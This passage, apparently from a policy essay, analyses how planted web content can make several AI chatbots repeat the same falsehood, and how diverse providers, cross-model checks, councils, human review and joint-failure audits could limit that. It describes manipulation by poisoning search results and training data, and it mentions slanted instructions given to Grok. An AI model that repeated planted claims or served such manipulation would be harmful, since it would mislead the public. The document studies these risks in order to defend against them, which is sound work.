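A manipulator can also use agreement between chatbots. In false corroboration, several providers repeat a claim from one planted source, and people mistake this for independent confirmation. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the story appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. On X, the Grok and Perplexity accounts also rated it true, and Perplexity's post cited "multiple credible reports".

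Someone who put NewsGuard's question to two of the 11 chatbots, chosen at random, would have had a 27% chance of getting the false story from both. There was a 55% chance that only one would repeat it, and the difference between the answers might have prompted a careful person to look further.

The confidence that several confirmations justify depends on where they come from. Suppose a person thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each chatbot confirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One confirmation then justifies 80% confidence. The table shows what three confirmations justify.

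| What the three confirmations rest on | Justified confidence |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 98.5% |
| Checks with a common cause 40% of the time | 88% |
| One check that all three repeat | 80% |
| A planted page that would make all three confirm the claim even if it were false | 50% |

In the last case the answers carry no information, but a person who assumes the chatbots checked independently will be almost certain that the claim is true. If there were only one provider, nobody would count its answer three times. Several brand names can therefore make a planted falsehood more convincing than a monopoly would.

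Users usually can't tell which row of the table applies. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's fact-checking answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Even when chatbots link to sources, different pages can all repeat one press release, as earlier examples showed.

Community Notes, a more independent check, may also be losing contributors. It lets X users write corrections, which appear under a post if enough other users rate them helpful. In a study described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the earlier trend. If people ask a chatbot instead of writing a note, an extra AI provider could leave the public with fewer independent checks. But notes were never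 a complete substitute. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a visible note, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

### Why variety may still be worth having

In the arithmetic so far, a single attempt tests every provider at once. The comparison shifts in favour of variety if each provider needs its own attack. Suppose a manipulator can make five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success. Against one shared model, there is a 67% chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and the falsehood then reaches everyone. Against five equal providers that each need a separate attack, the chance of at least one success is still 67%, but the falsehood reaches only 20% of users on average. Variety cuts average exposure by more than two-thirds. Its benefit therefore depends heavily on how often an attack that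 works on one provider also works on others. The hot-dog article worked on two companies' products at once, while the Pravda network's pages appeared mainly in the answers of one or two chatbots.

Even when one attempt tests every provider, variety is worthwhile if universal belief in a falsehood is bad enough. Suppose a claim does one unit of harm if it reaches any audience and additional harm if it reaches everyone. With five equal providers, each with a 20% chance of accepting the claim, variety is better when the additional harm is more than about 2.4 units. The common cause does not change this threshold, because variety makes no difference when all the providers answer alike. A false claim about the dose of a medicine probably falls below the threshold, since each victim suffers regardless of what others believe. A false report that an election has been called off could easily exceed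 it, because people who know better can warn the rest.

A manipulator could share answers selectively even if there were only one provider. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Asking five such chatbots ten times each also gives a 92% chance. In practice, repeated answers from one model are more alike than answers from different models, so five providers do give the manipulator more to choose from. But they also let critics respond to a misleading screenshot by showing that the other four chatbots gave different answers, while with a single provider critics could only show another answer from the same chatbot.

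Agreement between providers can also be more persuasive when their users distrust one another. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds. The bots could share a bias, since both draw on much of the same web content. But Republicans who would dismiss this finding from a chatbot Democrats prefer have more reason to consider it when their own chatbot gives the same result.

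## How could several providers be made a better check?

Few people compare chatbots' answers, so most people miss chances to notice falsehoods. Software could compare the answers automatically, and developers and governments could make chatbots differ in more useful ways. A comparison is more useful when people can learn more from the chatbots' agreement or disagreement.

### What agreement and disagreement reveal

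Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors. They disagree on 10.8% of questions. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so the chance that a given chatbot is mistaken rises from 10% to 50%. When they agree, that chance falls only to 5.2%. If their errors were independent, agreement would bring it down to 1.2%.

Shared training data makes agreement less informative because it can give both chatbots the same wrong answer. It also makes disagreement rarer, but when two chatbots contradict each other, at least one of them must still be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way to test models on one particular application, draws the same contrast. In its tests, the first faulty translation that went unnoticed was discovered when a second model, tried for cost reasons, gave a different result.

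How consistently a single model repeats an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models. The answers were collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who asked a model each question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often correct, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect relationship. On science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

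Ding also used 46 of the science questions to check whether another company's models made the same confident mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on 10 of the 14 they both missed, again about twice the chance level. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 of 12, which could have been luck. The models tended to repeat these shared wrong answers, so someone who treated consistency as confidence would have seen two companies' models agree with apparent confidence. The sample is small, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys.

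A larger panel of AI judges helps less than one would expect from its size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that even a unanimous verdict from ten AI judges carried only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would provide.

### Using a second model to look for mistakes

A company could have a second model check every answer without asking it to write its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested a method in which the second model reads the question and the first model's answer. A program then calculates the probability that the second model assigns to each word of the answer. If the first model wrongly states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second will likely give "1942" a low probability, and the program flags the answer.

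On a broad multiple-choice exam, this method gave a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. The check adds little computation, since reading an answer takes far less than writing one. But the models were small, and on some tests of factual recall the first model's own uncertainty worked better. The method would also miss a falsehood that both models had learned, because the second model would give it a high probability.

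Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often that happens. They gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims and used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. False agreement occurs when both models in a pair accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

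p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

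The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Making the models more accurate can therefore improve detection more than making them more different.

Across the pairs of models in the study, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. That is useful, especially when there is no other check, but the other 60% went undetected. Manipulation did not cause most of these errors, and a planted claim that led both models to the same error would add to the undetected share.

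### Products that consult several models

Some companies already sell the comparison as a product. Microsoft's Researcher, a tool that writes long reports, has a mode called Critique in which a GPT model drafts a report and Claude reviews it. Another mode, Model Council, asks both models the same question separately. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Critique scored 7 points higher than the best earlier system on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with detailed marking schemes. The two systems came from different companies and probably differed in much more than the second model, so the result doesn't show how much the review contributed.

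OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, ran a more revealing test of its own product, Fusion. Several models research a question separately, another compares their reports, and a final answer draws on the comparison. Thomas, in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, gives these DRACO scores, with Claude Opus 4.8 combining the reports each time:

| Models that researched the question | Score |
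|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone, with nothing to combine | 58.8% |
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |

Asking Opus twice and combining the results improved the score by 6.7 points. Replacing the second Opus with GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 more, and part of that may reflect GPT-5.5's slightly higher score on its own. Most of the gain therefore came from asking a second time and carefully combining the answers, which one company can do by itself. Fusion often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary request. Every model in this test also searched the web through the same supplier, Exa, so one page planted in Exa's results could have reached the whole panel.

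Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, ran the same tasks without web search. Their council, which combined answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, scored 70.98. That was well above GPT and Gemini, but Claude alone scored 70.52, and the difference could have been due to chance. The council also generated about three times as much text as Claude.

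How the council treated minority points matters more for manipulation. When all three models' answers met a requirement in the marking scheme, the final answer met it 99.1% of the time. When only one did, the figure was 51.1%. If one chatbot in three mentioned that no regulator had issued the sweetener ruling, a council like this might easily leave it out, although most of the lost points were probably details that the other models had omitted rather than facts they had contradicted. Wu and colleagues save the intermediate notes, so a reviewer can look for dissents that the final answer dropped. A product designed to detect manipulation would show the user these dissents.

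A simple majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) found that councils of models were 4.25 to 9.5 points more accurate than their members, but that figure compares each council with its members' pooled accuracy, not with its best member.

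A program that sent each question to the right model would keep the best model from being outvoted. In one of Chen's tests, a perfect program would have scored 96.7%, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. The four programs actually tested achieved almost none of that gain. One, a GPT model given descriptions of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model. A question's wording is evidently little help in predicting which model will get it right when the others fail.

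Forecasting offers better evidence for variety. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the combinations of models that best predict world events. The strongest groups contained accurate models that made different mistakes, and Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions were less like the others'. However, xAI changed Grok's instructions three times in 2025, with slanted results. A model that improves a panel's forecasts when nobody is tampering with it can still be the one most exposed to capture.

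### Adding people

People are less accurate than leading models on many tests, but their mistakes are more varied. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked models from seven companies whether news headlines were genuine and compared their answers with those of people who had judged the same kind of headlines. Some headlines were fakes, made by swapping two groups, such as men and women, in a real headline. The similarity of errors averaged 0.387 between people and 0.855 between models, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the closest possible relationship).

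| Crowd | Average member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 61.1% |
| Models | 61% | 65.2% |

A crowd of people therefore did about as well as one model. Averaging models could even make a slant worse. Only a minority of the models showed a gender bias individually, but their combined ratings showed a clear one. When Abels and Lenaerts added randomly chosen people to a group of strong models, the mixed group was more accurate than the models alone because the people corrected some of the models' shared errors. Giving more weight to members who had done well on similar headlines worked best, but this requires past questions with known answers.

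People are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to ask them only when the AI's confidence is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rated the factual accuracy of statements correctly 87.7% of the time, and people did so 75.1% of the time. But people did better on the roughly one in seven statements where the AI was least confident, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Giving those statements to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

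Having people check an AI's uncertain answers helps less as the AI's lead over people grows. Across nine sets of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI beat people by an average of 19 points, and on its least confident answers human help added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Such checks are also a weak defence against a planted claim that the AI repeats confidently, because nobody would be asked to check it.

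People's views may not stay varied if they get them from chatbots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* points out that many forecasters can now consult the same AI, which could make their errors more alike even if they never speak to one another. The most useful people to check the sweetener claim would be those who bring other evidence, for instance by phoning the regulator. A few journalists doing this could help more than a large crowd voting on what they had read online.

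### Building providers that differ

Another approach is to change the providers so that one planted claim reaches fewer of them. A separate search index mainly improves containment, and the European Union has funded OpenWebSearch.eu to build an open one that others can use. Building an index is expensive, as OpenAI's years of work on its own suggest. A separate index also helps only if it holds different pages or ranks them differently, because a second crawler can find a planted page as easily as the first.

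An archive made before the attack would not contain the planted page. A chatbot could compare an answer from today's web with one from a copy made a year ago and warn the user if a long-established claim had changed. The warning would often be a false alarm, since real news changes answers too. An old archive also can't help with a subject that someone has just invented.

Publicly funded models would add a different kind of owner. Swiss public institutions released one, Apertus, in 2025. If a company slanted its own model, a public one could keep giving unslanted answers, though the government that paid for it might be able to slant it instead. A public model might also learn from the same text as company models. The non-profit OLMo models, for example, learn mostly from Common Crawl, so comments planted across the web could end up in their training data too.

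Developers could also try to train models to make different errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail together. The answer depends on why they fail. If an error comes from random choices made during training, additional training runs can help. For example, if each run has an independent 20% chance of getting a question wrong, the chance that three runs all get it wrong is 0.8%.

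If an error comes from a gap in the data, more runs won't help. Suppose one document in 1,000 covers a rare disease and a developer collects 1,000 documents at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them covers the disease, in which case every model trained on that collection will lack the same information. Tripling the collection cuts the chance to 5%, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more documents. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of need for more data. Its theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, not chatbots. Planted claims are a different problem, because collecting more of the web can bring in more copies of them.

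Directly rewarding language models for being different has worked less well so far. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained models one after another and penalised each for making the same predictions as the earlier ones. These models together did no better on text unlike their training data than models that differed only by chance.

### The trade-off with accuracy

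Developers can always make models differ by making some of them worse. Dividing the training data among them has this effect. Hodel and West's group of sixteen, for example, performed badly at first. The table compares two possible checkers for a chatbot that is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions.

| | Equally accurate checker | Weaker but more different checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's error rate | 10% | 25% |
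| Correlation with the chatbot's errors | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of the chatbot's errors that the checker exposes | 54% | 62% |
| Questions on which the two disagree | 10.8% | 27.4% |
| Chance that the chatbot is wrong when they disagree | 50% | 23% |

The weaker checker exposes slightly more errors but raises two and a half times as many alarms, most of them caused by its own mistakes. People would probably start to ignore it, but it could still be the better choice for an automated system that can easily investigate every alarm.

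Containment is harder to reconcile with weak providers. People who rely on a less accurate chatbot get its errors every day, and if it is also easier to fool, a manipulator can direct people to it. But resistance to manipulation differs from general accuracy, so a provider that scores slightly lower on exams but checks official sources might be a safer choice for news.

### Audits that publish joint failures

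Leaderboards rank models by their individual scores, which don't show how well the models together would protect people. Chen proposes measuring the all-wrong rate directly. The table gives three possible results for an audit of models A, B and C on 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's score | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Questions that any two given models both get wrong | 8 | 8 | 20 |
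| Questions that exactly two models get wrong | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions that all three get wrong | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Questions that the majority gets right | 76 | 92 | 80 |

A leaderboard would look the same in all three cases. An auditor could recognise Result 3, which is what three copies of one model would produce, by comparing the models in pairs. Results 1 and 2 have the same individual scores and the same overlap between every pair, so only a count of the failures shared by all three models can distinguish them. Someone who compared all three models would always see a warning in Result 1 but would meet eight unanimous errors in Result 2. Result 2 is still better for voting, so an audit should publish both figures.

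Such audits are cheap by the standards of AI research. Chen's measurements across 67 models cost about $111 in usage fees, not counting staff time or earlier trial runs. But an audit needs many questions, because joint failures can be rare. If an audit of 300 randomly chosen questions finds no joint failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Ordinary questions reveal little about manipulation, so a useful audit would also include newly invented claims and score them separately. It would test the products people use, with search turned on, and record whether they give the same wrong answers. Auditors should be careful about publishing the exact questions that every model failed, because manipulators could use them to choose targets.

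Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. An auditor gives each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30–78% of false agreements in the models' written verdicts. But a model that has fully absorbed a planted claim will accept it and reject the opposite, so the check will find no contradiction.

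### Disclosure, purchasing and competition

People can't tell how many of their sources are independent unless they know what the sources share. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, advises companies and regulators to consider where models come from when they assess a system of AI agents. It also recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous question as a possible warning sign, and including human review or rule-based checks among the tests. For public chatbots, the equivalent of checking where models come from would be a label naming the underlying model, the search suppliers and any model whose outputs the company used in training.

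The EU's AI Act already requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. That summary doesn't identify the index a chatbot searches when someone asks a question, which matters most for a newly planted page. Naming search suppliers would require little of companies beyond giving up some commercial secrecy, and would help journalists choose chatbots that are worth comparing. It would also help manipulators choose an index to target, though they can already learn much of this by testing the products.

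Governments could use their purchasing to encourage variety, as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems in 2003. An agency buying a second AI system to check the first could reject any product that uses the same base model or search supplier as the first. This rule would be easy to put in a contract, but it would reduce the choice of products and probably raise the price. A government could also use its purchasing to reduce variety, by requiring all its suppliers to meet one political standard.

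Geer and colleagues also wanted competition authorities to consider the risks of uniformity. In AI, authorities could object when two companies plan to merge their separate search indexes. But some remedies for market power might reduce variety. In September 2025 a US court ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. This may help smaller companies challenge Google, but if they build their products on Google's data, the public could get more chatbots that all find the same planted page.

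Another risk of helping more companies enter the market is that new providers may be easier to fool. Mistral's models finished in the bottom third of the Estonian propaganda test, although the company is an obvious choice for a European government that wants an alternative to American and Chinese providers. A buyer could set a minimum score on fresh planted claims, then choose the passing product that shares the fewest failures with those it already uses.
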